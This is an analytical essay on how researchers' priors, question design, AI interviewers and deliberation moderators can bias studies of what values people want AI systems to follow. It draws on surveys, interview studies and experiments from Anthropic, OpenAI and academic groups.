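# Keeping researchers' own views out of studies of what people want from AI

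## What these studies do and how a researcher's view can enter them

Value elicitation is research that asks people, by survey, interview or deliberation, which values an artificial intelligence (AI) system should follow. AI companies and academics run such studies, mostly about chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). Analysts decide what to ask participants, what their answers mean and which answers to report. They include question writers, interviewers, coders, statisticians and drafters, as well as any AI model that does one of these jobs. An analyst's prior is what he or she believes or hopes about the answer before seeing the data. Interpretive bias occurs when analysts systematically read, label or summarise answers in ways that favour their priors. They can do this without being dishonest or noticing it.

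Developers ask the public about values because they have to write values down. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, with the help of a long document that directly shapes how Claude behaves, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. So a few employees set defaults for a very large number of users. Neither company thinks its employees should do this alone. OpenAI argued in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and Anthropic hopes that its conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others might inform the constitution. An earlier project, *Collective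 Constitutional AI* (2024), set out a method for bringing public input into training.

Most of these studies are surveys, interviews or deliberations. In a survey, many people answer the same fixed questions. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for Anthropic's first Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). In an interview, participants answer in their own words and the interviewer follows up. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with Claude users in 159 countries. In a deliberation, participants read briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups before they give their views. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum where 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents.

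Analysts make their choices at different stages in different formats. A survey writer makes most of them before anyone answers, by fixing the list of options. In an interview study, the hard choices come after the interviews, when someone has to turn thousands of pages of transcripts into a few findings. Organisers of a deliberation also choose what participants learn before they speak. At the Stanford forum, academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing materials for balance.

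### Values, preferences and attitudes

A value is a standard by which people judge what is good or worth doing, such as honesty. A preference is a ranking of options, such as one reply over another. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as AI companies. Researchers often measure one of these and report on another. For example, someone may prefer the shorter of two chatbot replies because she is in a hurry, so her choice is weak evidence that she values brevity.

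The Public Record is mostly a study of attitudes. It shows that 64% of Americans worry about AI taking jobs, but not what they would want an AI system to do when an employer asks it to automate a department. OpenAI's 2025 study collected preferences by having about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible replies to each of a series of prompts and explain their rankings. An analyst has to infer people's values from those rankings. *Beyond Preferences*, a 2026 paper, starts from the reasons and values that people state, so an analyst has less to infer but still has to make some inferences.

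The research field that uses these results often doesn't distinguish values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They started with four heavily cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Two of five co-authors read each paper and filled in a questionnaire about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% worked from principles. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

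The review also shows, on a small scale, how researchers' views can enter a study. Its first questionnaire had no item on whether a paper defines values. The co-authors added one after an initial reading gave them the impression that few papers did, so the people who answered it already expected a "no". They also had trouble answering it consistently. Two readers gave the same answer about 75% of the time, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.22, on a scale where 0 means coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they agree perfectly. (Kappa tends to run low when one answer dominates, as it does here.) Agreement was 53% on whether a paper's idea of value was "thin" (abstract) or "thick" (rooted in a social setting). The text of the review puts average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen percentages in its own table average 70%. The field's vagueness is probably real, since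 79% is far from an even split, but the exact figure is less trustworthy.

How researchers define values determines what their study should look like. Smart and colleagues contrast two traditions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as a fixed set of categories, common to all cultures and fairly stable through adult life. If that is right, a well-made list and a rating scale can measure them. The anthropologist David Graeber saw value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms their society recognises. A researcher who accepts Graeber's account will distrust the list and want to know the situation in which somebody invoked "privacy" or "respect". The analyst's first choice is therefore a definition, made before any questions are written, and it already favours some answers.

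### Do the people who build AI want what the public wants?

Analysts' own views would do little harm if analysts and the public wanted the same things. The most direct comparison, now more than four years old, is *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) gave the same survey to 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, often including labelling training data) and 175 AI practitioners. After removing people who failed more than one attention check, they had 516, 607 and 140 respondents in the three groups, respectively.

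Participants first picked the five most important values from a list of twelve. They then rated how much particular values mattered in four invented cases: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting loan repayment, a marketing firm matching advertisements to viewers and a streaming service recommending films. Last, they chose between conflicting values, for example by deciding whether developers should collect less sensitive data even if that made predictions less accurate.

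In the census-matched sample, 76% put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most values as less important. With demographics and scenario held constant, their ratings of privacy, accountability and transparency were 0.08 to 0.10 below a baseline of roughly 0.8. The crowdworkers' answers were much like the general public's. All three groups agreed on some conflicts between values, putting safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency.

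Politics accounts for part of the gap. Fifty-two percent of the practitioners called themselves liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and liberal-leaning respondents were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about 27% of the practitioners' different view of fairness, so most of the gap has some other source.

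On this evidence, the gap runs opposite to what a critic of the industry might have guessed, which is that engineers would prize performance and neglect fairness. Correcting for analysts' priors by assuming which way they lean could therefore add to the bias.

The finding may not fully apply in 2026, because the paper appeared in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and none of its four cases involves a chatbot or an agent. The practitioners were volunteers who reported their own expertise, 156 from an open call on Twitter and 19 from mailing lists at one large technology company. They all worked on AI, but that is a wider group than people who run value elicitation studies. Newer evidence also suggests a gap, though less directly. In the Public Record, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home worried less about every listed harm, trusted AI companies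 more, and were markedly less inclined to want development slowed or stopped. Researchers at AI companies are probably more like these heavy users than like everyone else.

Analysts whose priorities differ from those of the people they study may project their own onto the data. The difference alone does not prove that they do, because some part of the study must also let their views affect the results.

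### One answer, from question to rule

In an invented example, an interviewer asks a participant who looks after her elderly father what she would want from an AI system that helps with his medicines. She replies, "It should tell me straight if it isn't sure. But I don't want it frightening Dad. And it mustn't ring the doctor without asking me."

Asking what she would *want* is already a choice. If the question had been what would worry her, she might have mentioned the phone call first. Wording can also carry an assumption. In *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Meta lists guiding questions for the Stanford forum. One of them, "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?", assumes that users see some. When an AI model conducts the interviews, it also acts as a second analyst when the questions are written. With Anthropic's tool, researchers define the study's questions and goals,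 and Claude then drafts the interview guide.

The interviewer then has time to follow up on only one of the carer's three wishes. He asks why honesty matters to her, and she talks about it for two minutes, so her transcript is now mostly about honesty. An interviewer who cared more about human control would have asked about the phone call, and the transcript would have been about permission. Someone who reads the transcript later may well attribute its emphasis to her.

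A coder then labels passages of the transcript with codes from a written list, the codebook. Suppose one code is "wants the truth even when it is upsetting". The carer wants it for herself but apparently not for her father, so it is unclear whether the code applies. The coding instructions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) carefully limit the coder's discretion. Coders can mark a value as desired, not desired, mixed or absent, but they must give evidence before each code and may not infer anything beyond explicit statements. Under such rules "mixed" seems to fit best, but a coder who thinks honesty matters most could still read her first sentence as her real answer and the second as a remark about tone.

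The count brings in arithmetic. Say the study has 200 interviews, of which 60 have the code "desired", 20 "mixed", 70 "not desired" and 50 "not present". The share who want the truth even when it is upsetting is then:

- 60 out of 200, or 30%, if only clear statements count
- 80 out of 200, or 40%, if mixed answers count as well
- 60 out of 150, or 40%, if people who never raised the subject drop out of the total

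Real studies involve choices like these. For the figure of 64% worried about jobs, Anthropic counted everyone who answered "somewhat worried" or higher on a five-point scale, and a stricter cut-off could only have lowered it. In a later rating exercise, OpenAI showed participants six ready-made criteria for a good reply and let them add their own. Only the participant who wrote an added criterion saw and rated it. In such a study, the carer's point about frightening her father would have had one supporter, unless someone else wrote it in too.

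The person drafting the headline picks one result out of many. "Four in ten want the hard truth from AI" and "Most people do not ask AI for the hard truth" both fit the 40% count. OpenAI's summary of its 2025 study was that people largely agree with the Model Spec. That summary is based on an agreement rate of about 80% between participants' rankings and those of an AI model that OpenAI had told to apply the Spec. A different drafter could have led with the remaining disagreement, which clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of the work, so it had some interest in the more favorable headline. It also published the data, which lets others check its summary.

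In the last step, someone writes a rule. "State uncertainty plainly" would fit the headline but leave out the father's case, which adding "and adapt the delivery to the listener" would cover. In one of OpenAI's two procedures, a researcher read through the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes to the Spec. An AI model then judged whether people's written reasons supported each change. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

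### Shared bias and individual bias

Since every one of these choices is open to another analyst, an obvious check is to have several analysts do the work and compare their results. A simple model shows what the comparison can detect:

result of analyst j = V + S + B_j + e_j

V stands for the views the participants actually hold. S is shared bias, which all the compared analysts have in common. B_j is the individual bias of analyst j, a steady lean away from the group's common position, so these biases average to zero across the whole pool. The term e_j is noise, such as slips, the effects of fatigue, or coding the same passage differently a week later.

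Suppose V, the share of participants in the invented study who want the truth even when it is upsetting, is 30%. Suppose also that every analyst learned to count a mixed answer as a yes. This adds 10 points to everyone's result, so S = +10. Individual bias and noise together scatter the results with a standard deviation of 6 points, so one analyst might report 34% and another 47%.

Now take 25 analysts and average them. Their average will come out near 30 + 10 = 40%. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an average and the one an endless supply of similar analysts would give, is 6 divided by the square root of 25, or 1.2 points. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 37.5% to 42.5%. The true figure lies more than eight standard errors below the average. The estimate is precise and wrong, and more analysts hardly help:

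| Analysts | Expected average | Standard error | Typical distance from the true 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.0 points | 11.7 points |
| 25 | 40% | 1.2 points | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 40% | 0.6 points | 10.0 points |

The last column combines the two sources of error: it is the square root of S² plus the squared standard error.

Large samples have the same weakness. Anthropic gives a national margin of sampling error of ±0.6 percentage points for the Public Record. That margin describes how much the percentages would change if YouGov asked another sample of similar people the same questions. All 51,993 respondents chose their hopes from the same list of 17, and the margin doesn't account for any bias in that list.

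Comparing analysts can reveal individual bias and noise but not shared bias, because subtracting one analyst's result from another's cancels both V and S and leaves only the differences in B and e. The results would look the same if V were 40% and S were zero, or if V were 50% and S were −10 points. To tell B from e, researchers can, for example, have each analyst code the same text twice, since a steady lean will recur and noise mostly will not. To show that a lean is interpretive bias, and not just a habit of reading strictly or generously, they also need to know the analyst's prior.

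Whether a bias is shared depends on which analysts are included. If 25 analysts are added who were taught to read the same transcripts in a way that takes 10 points off, their average will be near 20%. The bias shared within each group then shows up as a 20-point gap between the groups. The midpoint is correct here only because the two biases are equal and opposite, which nobody could know from the results. Adding copies of a single AI model would not expose a bias in this way, because they would all share it. OpenAI notes that the model it used to apply the Spec had earlier training on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. A hundred copies would all have that influence, so their agreement would not be evidence against it.

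The model makes the simplifying assumption that there is one V to find. A follower of Graeber might object that the carer holds no general view on honesty, only a view about her father and his pills. The objection has force, and the practical reply is to define V narrowly enough that a participant could confirm or deny it. Asking participants could also help estimate S, which requires information from outside the pool of analysts. For example, someone could ask the carer whether "wants the truth even when it is upsetting" is what she meant.

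## Writing survey questions and conducting interviews

A survey can record only the answers it lets people give. Edmond Awad and colleagues hoped that the Moral Machine, an online experiment they published in 2018, would help develop ethical principles for machines that people around the world could accept. Participants saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. Many preferred to spare the young over the old, but nobody could answer that the car should ignore age. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a version with a third option, to treat the people equally. Most of their participants chose it when the people differed in traits such as age, gender or social status.

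A forced choice can hide what most people want. Suppose 80% of people want the car to ignore age, 15% want it to favour the young and 5% want it to favour the old. If the survey offers only the last two options, the 80% have to pick one of them. If 70% of that group pick the young, they add 56% of the sample to the 15% who hold that view, and the researchers report that 71% of people want cars to favour the young.

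The forced choice measures only which way people lean when they must choose. It can be defended because a car whose brakes have failed may have to hit somebody, and an option to treat everyone equally lets participants avoid a decision that the car's designers still face. But anyone turning the results into a rule first needs to know whether people want age to count at all, because a rule that favoured the young would suit only 15% of the people in the example.

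Longer lists also affect results. The Public Record asked Americans to pick three of 17 hopes for AI. Curing diseases came first, with 48%, and hopes for AI as a therapist or a remedy for loneliness came last. If everyone picks three of 17 hopes, the average hope gets about 18%, however people feel about AI. Respondents could pick as many harms as they liked from a list of 20, and 64% worried about jobs. Because only the hopes question limited their picks, the higher figure for jobs doesn't show that fear outweighs hope, and Anthropic warns that the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

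Survey participants could point out missing answer options before a survey runs, but researchers seldom ask them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage. Only six of the 44 had authors from the Global South, and 11 had no author from the countries where the study took place. These figures don't show how much the answers shifted as a result, and some teams may have run pretests without reporting them.

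A representative sample, which 14 of the 44 AI papers claimed to have, can't make up for questions that some respondents read differently. In an example from British health research that Tahaei and colleagues recount, one survey found that 1% of Bangladeshi women in the United Kingdom smoked and another found 6%, while surveys of people who identified as European showed no such discrepancy.

### The interviews with 80,508 Claude users

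In an interview, people can raise something the researcher left out. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is the largest study of this kind about AI. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, Claude with special instructions. In all, 80,508 people did so, in 70 languages.

Claude asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Two participants published their transcripts, as *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *anthropic research subject #80,508*. In both, Claude asked the main questions in the same order and in almost the same words. In paraphrase, they were:

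1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you had a magic wand, what in your life would you have AI help with?
3. Can you tell me about a time when working with AI felt like a step toward that vision?
4. Could AI develop in ways that go against your vision or what you value?
5. Is there anything else we should understand?

Asking about "your life" steers people towards personal benefits. Anthropic classed the hopes of 9.4% of participants as "societal transformation", a category that includes curing diseases, but 48% of Americans in the Public Record put cures among their top three hopes. The samples and counting rules differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the wording. Still, the 9.4% is poor evidence that people care little about what AI does for society.

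The third question is worded as if AI has already helped. Anthropic reports that 81% of people said yes when asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision. But in both published transcripts, Claude asked for an example, beginning "Can you tell me about a time", so a participant with nothing to report had to contradict the question. It's unclear from two transcripts how often Claude used this wording, but it would tend to raise the figure.

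Follow-up questions can also suggest wording that participants then accept. In *Interview with Claude*, a visual effects artist wanted an assistant that would send reminders, keep a calendar up to date and buy groceries. Claude suggested that "the deeper goal" was to free up mental bandwidth for the work that mattered, and asked, "Does that sound right?" The artist said yes. This was a reasonable summary, but "mental bandwidth" was Claude's phrase, and a coder would find it in the transcript with the participant's agreement. The phrase also appears in Anthropic's published summary of what about a third of participants wanted. Many of them may have used it unprompted, but only the full transcripts would show how many.

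Claude's questions about why people wanted what they said they wanted matter more, because one of the main findings depends on them. Anthropic writes that many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned other priorities once Claude asked for their reasons. It describes one wish to automate emails as "in actuality" a wish for more time with family. Such questions can uncover reasons that a survey would miss. But a person can truly want both, and by writing "in actuality" Anthropic ranks time with family above faster emails.

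After the interviews, Claude sorted the answers. It gave each person one main hope but recorded every concern they raised, an average of 2.3. Nine categories of hope and the 1% of people with no vision add up to almost exactly 100%, which leaves no room for "other". When Anthropic instead counted everyone who discussed a benefit anywhere in the interview, the results were very different. Learning was the main hope of 8.4% of participants, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit. Time freedom was the main hope of 11.1%, but half mentioned saving time.

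The researchers' grouping of the nine categories also influences the conclusion. Anthropic says that about a third of the hopes were about making room for life and about a quarter were about better work. Its percentages fit if the first group consists of life management (13.5%), time freedom (11.1%) and financial independence (9.7%), totaling 34.3%, and the second consists of professional excellence (18.8%) and entrepreneurship (8.7%), totaling 27.5%. But Anthropic's description of financial independence includes earning income and building a business. If that category were counted as work, work would lead by 37.2% to 24.6%, and Anthropic's conclusion that most people want to live better, "not simply work faster", would be harder to defend.

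It is less clear what Anthropic told Claude to look for. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, object that the company did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions. The concern is reasonable because when Anthropic (2025) tested the tool earlier on 1,250 professionals, its researchers put their hypotheses about each group into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. An interviewer that knows what the researchers expect can steer an interview toward that result by following up on the answers that fit.

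### Did the order of the questions link hopes to fears?

The study's best-known finding is that hopes and fears go together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic found such links for all five pairs of benefits and harms it measured, and concluded that people don't divide into optimists and pessimists.

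The company gives two reasons for caution. The participants were active Claude users, who had already found AI useful. The interview also asked for a positive vision first and then for concerns that would go against it, which may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between the two. People may also have put less effort into later answers. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay that draws on the study's appendix, reports that 97.6% of answers about hopes had substance, compared with 88.1% of answers about concerns, which is consistent with a drop in effort.

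Anthropic argues that question order can't fully explain the links between the benefits and harms people mentioned. If the structure of the interview had produced these links, it says, they should be about equally strong for all five pairs and in all groups of people. But people who mentioned a benefit were between 1.6 and 3.0 times as likely as expected to mention the matching harm, depending on the pair, and some pairs differed considerably between groups.

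A small calculation can test the first part of this argument. Suppose that hopes and fears are unrelated in people's minds. Some people mention a benefit and would not have raised the matching harm unprompted, but the interview prompts 30% of them to raise it. The 30% is the same for all five pairs. Let b be the share of participants who mention the benefit, h the share who mention the harm, and q the share who would have mentioned the harm anyway. Then:

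h = q + b × 0.3 × (1 − q)

For emotional support, b is 16% and h is 12%, so q must be about 7.6%. Among people who mention the benefit, the share who mention the harm is 7.6% plus 30% of the remaining 92.4%, or 35.3%. That is 2.9 times the 12% found among all participants. The same steps give these results for the other pairs:

| Benefit and harm | Mention benefit | Mention harm | Multiplier from order alone |
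|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support and dependence | 16% | 12% | 2.9 |
| Learning and loss of thinking skills | 33% | 17% | 2.1 |
| Economic empowerment and displacement | 28% | 18% | 2.1 |
| Saving time and illusory productivity | 50% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Better decisions and unreliability | 22% | 37% | 1.4 |

An interview that affects every topic equally therefore produces multipliers from 1.4 to 2.9, close to the range that Anthropic offers as evidence against such an effect. The multipliers differ because some topics come up more often than others. Half the participants mentioned saving time, so its multiplier could not exceed 2 even if everyone who feared illusory productivity had also praised the time saved.

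The calculation doesn't fit the economic pair, for which Anthropic found the weakest link. The correlation was +0.16, which corresponds to a multiplier of a little under 1.6 rather than 2.1, so something else must explain the difference. People may connect their economic hopes and fears less closely, or the question may bring some fears to mind more easily than others. For example, someone who wants AI to help her start a business has little reason to mention other people's layoffs when asked what would go against her vision, but someone who confides in a chatbot may well think of dependence.

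Differences between groups are no stronger evidence against an order effect, because groups differ in what they hope for and Claude adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Anthropic also argues that enthusiasts named the downsides of their favourite use of AI when they might have been expected to defend it, but the interview had just asked them for downsides.

The strongest evidence for a real link may be a comparison in the appendix to *What do you want from AI?*, where the average correlation between benefit and harm was +0.20 when people spoke from experience and +0.07 when they were speculating. Perhaps people discover the harms of AI by using it. However, Claude asked people to describe their experience just before it asked about concerns, so those with an experience to describe had the subject fresh in mind.

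### How far an interviewer can move the answers

A 2025 experiment suggests that AI interviewers can influence answers even without leading questions, though some researchers expect them to avoid this kind of influence. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) argue that AI interviews with non-leading questions keep the main advantage of open-ended surveys, which is that they don't prime people (put ideas into their heads).

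In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. Some people answered only multiple-choice questions, some had only an interview with an AI, and others did both, with the interview either before or after the questions. The researchers told the AI not to ask leading questions and to ask at most three follow-ups, but it sometimes asked more.

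People who had the interview before the multiple-choice question were 0.35 points more favourable, on a seven-point scale, to letting undocumented immigrants stay legally than people who had it afterwards (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). Answers on tariffs did not shift. The order also affected the reasons people gave. About nine of 41 reasons (22%) came up more often in one order than the other, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about two. Supporters of tariffs talked more about domestic production when the multiple-choice question came first, and more about protecting jobs when the interview did. For value elicitation, the change in reasons matters more than the 0.35-point difference, because researchers often infer people's values from their reasons.

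Explaining an answer to the AI also made people's views slightly more extreme when they answered the same question again, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. A plain written "why?" had a similar effect on immigration, 0.057 points, although the interval for that estimate just included zero. Much of the shift may therefore come from giving reasons, regardless of who asks for them.

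The AI was told not to lead participants, so the experiment can't show what effect an interviewer who did would have. The closest evidence is on questions like Claude's "Does that sound right?". In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 1,800 people. Some of the chatbots assigned a code to an answer during the survey and asked the participant to confirm it. The chatbots coded moderately well, but participants tended to agree with them, which slightly increased the number of wrong codes left uncorrected.

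An interviewer can change a study's results without persuading anyone, just by asking about one of a participant's concerns and not another.

### One interviewer for everyone

Survey researchers have long known that answers depend partly on who asks. If one interviewer nods when people mention privacy and another doesn't, for example, people who had the same interviewer will give slightly more similar answers than they otherwise would. The usual measure of this effect is ρ (rho), the correlation between the answers of two people who had the same interviewer, or equivalently the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers.

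Even a small ρ adds up, because each answer resembles those of all the interviewer's other participants. If every interviewer conducts m interviews, the variance of the average answer grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each interviewer holds 50 interviews and the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer (ρ) is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. In that case, 2,000 interviews held by 40 interviewers give only as much information as 2,000 / 1.98, or about 1,010, interviews with no interviewer effects. For a result of 50%, the margin of error rises from ±2.2 to ±3.1 percentage points.

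Using one AI interviewer for everyone removes differences between interviewers, but not the interviewer's influence on the answers. All participants share that influence, so it is part of the shared bias S in the model from the previous section. The ordinary margin of error for 80,508 people is tiny, but it doesn't include this bias.

If we treat Claude and its instructions as one draw from a pool of interviewers that Anthropic could have used, and assume that ρ in this pool is again 0.02, the formula gives a design effect of about 1,611 for m = 80,508. The 80,508 interviews are then equivalent to about 50 independent ones. More participants would hardly help, since a single interviewer can never yield the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent interviews. The standard error on a result of 50% would be about 7 points, compared with 0.2 points if the interviewer had no influence. The true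 ρ for AI interviewers could be much lower than 0.02, but researchers can't estimate it from a study with only one interviewer.

Participants can't easily notice a shared tilt either. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for impartiality. That is encouraging for their willingness to take part, but a person who has had one interview doesn't know what another interviewer would have asked. Cotter and colleagues add that lacking a personal point of view doesn't make an interviewer neutral, because an AI model can reflect the outlook of its developers and its training data. They also point out that human interviewers can examine their own assumptions and publish them for readers to judge. Such disclosure informs readers about a tilt but doesn't measure it.

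Information from outside the interviews is more useful. In Anthropic's test with professionals, 65% of participants said that AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. When the company analysed how people used Claude, the split was 47% to 49%. Anthropic's possible explanations include differences between the two samples, people finishing tasks themselves after the chat ends, and professionals seeing their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. The interviewer may also have contributed to the gap, but the comparison can't separate its influence from these other factors.

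### Ways to reveal a tilt in the questions

Randomising the order of the questions would have been an easy check on the 81,000 interviews. If Claude had asked half the participants about concerns first, Anthropic could have compared two groups of about 40,000. For a fear that 12% of people mention, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been less than half a percentage point. AI interviewers seem able to follow such a script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviewed three studies of AI voice interviewers and found no reports of them inventing questions or asking questions out of order.

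Researchers can also randomise the wording of a question. Half the participants could hear "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision?" and the other half "Can you tell me about a time when it did?" Randomisation shows how much a choice like this affects the answers, but not which version is right. Austin and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they ask whether people's "true" attitude is the quick answer or the one they give after an interview. Researchers can at least report both results and treat the difference as part of their uncertainty.

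Researchers can also randomise where follow-ups appear. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recommends this in *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* because too many follow-ups early in a survey can make people drop out. If the people who leave have little patience for AI, the remaining sample will look more favourable to it.

Pretests can catch questions that participants understand differently from the writer. Before the main study, a researcher asks a few people to answer a question and then explain what they took it to mean. In the invented study from the previous section, the carer might say that she took "the truth even when it is upsetting" to mean bad news about her own health and hadn't thought of her father. The writer could then split the question in two. Researchers can do the same on a larger scale by adding written follow-ups to online surveys.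 According to the research that Barari and colleagues review, these follow-ups lead slightly more people to quit or change earlier answers, but such effects are rare and manageable. A pretest is less likely to reveal a subject that the writer never thought of, unless someone also asks what is missing.

Participants need to write some of the answer options themselves, and open interviews can supply these. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, interviews brought out considerations and arguments that a comprehensive set of standard questions had missed. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, people who talked to the AI gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than the other participants. Researchers can collect such answers in a first round and offer them as options to everyone in a second. OpenAI's rating exercise had no second round. Someone still has to merge similar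 suggestions and drop others, so this method reduces the analyst's influence but does not remove it.

Interviewers can also ask participants to confirm an interpretation of their answer, as long as they allow for people's tendency to agree. For example, an AI interviewer might assign 100 codes, of which 20 are wrong. If participants confirm 95% of the correct codes and half of the wrong ones, 86 codes remain, and 10 of them are wrong. The check would lower the error rate from 20% to about 12%. Asking participants to choose among several interpretations, including "none of these", should work better than asking them to confirm one.

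Finally, two people with opposing expectations can each write an interview guide. In the carer's study, one might expect people to want honesty above all, and the other might expect them to care more about keeping control. The researchers randomly assign participants to the two guides, and the same coders label all the transcripts, with the interviewer's questions hidden where possible. If 45% of people interviewed with the first guide want the hard truth, compared with 33% with the second, the guide affected the answers, and the researchers should report both figures together.

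The comparison needs a fairly large study. With 200 interviews per guide and results near 40%, the margin of error on the difference is almost ±10 points, so a 12-point gap would only just exceed it. With 2,000 per guide, the margin falls to ±3 points, but that many interviews would be expensive unless an AI conducted them cheaply. The evidence for using opposed guides is indirect. The experiment by Austin and colleagues shows that changing only the order of an interview and a multiple-choice question can alter people's reasons, and two guides would differ in much more than order. The guides would still share any assumption that both writers make. If neither writer thinks to ask whether the carer wants an AI system involved with her father's medicines at all, the two sets of interviews could agree perfectly without revealing whether she does.

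## Running deliberations and turning the results into rules for a model

An interviewer influences one participant at a time. The organisers of a deliberation can influence everyone before the discussion starts, because they choose:

- the topic and its wording
- the briefing materials
- the experts who answer questions
- the facilitators, also called moderators, who lead the small groups
- any starting statements that show participants what a contribution looks like
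- which contributions to remove or reword
- how much agreement counts as a consensus

The wording of a topic can limit the answers a jury considers. *DIY Democracy*, Citizen Network's guide to running citizens' juries, contrasts "How do we best stop poverty?", which leaves the remedy open, with "how much should we increase benefits by?", which assumes that benefits should rise. Similarly, if organisers asked a jury when an AI system should phone the doctor, they would be assuming that it may. The carer in the earlier example did not want it to do so without her permission.

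Organisers may also have preconceptions about deliberation itself. In *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, Anicker (2023) argues that researchers study these procedures with the same ideals they use to justify them, and that this biases their work. Anicker would rather treat a deliberation as a technology for shaping opinions. On that view, researchers would naturally measure how much each part of the deliberation shapes opinions.

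### How facilitators and briefings move opinions

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested what happens when a moderator takes sides. In a 2007 political science class, 107 students discussed which papers and exams their course should require. They talked in groups of about five and then held a binding vote, without knowing they were in an experiment. Some moderators stayed neutral, and others argued for an option the researchers had assigned at random.

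With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted to replace two of three short papers with a longer final one. When the moderator argued for that option, support rose by 20.5 percentage points. In the vote on exams, 93.9% of students with neutral moderators chose a midterm and a final exam on the later material. A moderator who argued against that option reduced support by about 20 points. Moderators who backed an option that was already popular had less room to change the result.

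The experiment was small. Students in the same group influence one another, so the 107 students amount to only about 21 groups. The moderators both endorsed a position and argued for it, so it is unclear whether students deferred to them or found their reasons convincing. The moderators also took sides openly, which academic organisers of deliberations try to prevent.

Moderators can influence a group's answers even when nobody assigns them a position. Spada and Vreeland recount a study of a national deliberation about economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, whose organisers picked moderators at random from civil society leaders and public officials. The groups' answers tracked their moderators' preferences, and differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. If each moderator leads five groups and ρ is one third, the formula used earlier for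 interviewers gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 1/3, or 2.33, so fifty groups would provide about as much information as 21 independent ones.

The effect of briefing materials is harder to determine. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* summarises an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues within a Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after a weekend of discussion. Participants received balanced briefings on two local issues, airport expansion and revenue sharing. The researchers randomly chose which issue each participant would discuss first, and repeated the survey before participants switched issues. Everyone had the same briefings, so any difference between the groups at that point came from the discussions.

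The discussions accounted for most of the change in attitudes on revenue sharing. They had a smaller effect on the airport question, probably because people had already heard so much about it. Nobody in the experiment read a slanted briefing, so these results don't show that one would be harmless. In three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms, by contrast, jurors' opinions changed most while they were receiving information.

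Most people have probably thought less about how an AI agent should behave than about whether to expand their local airport, so deliberations about AI may produce large shifts in opinion. Organisers could measure how much of the shift comes from the briefing by randomly assigning groups to opposed briefings, like the opposed interview guides described earlier.

### Collective Constitutional AI, from recruitment to trained model

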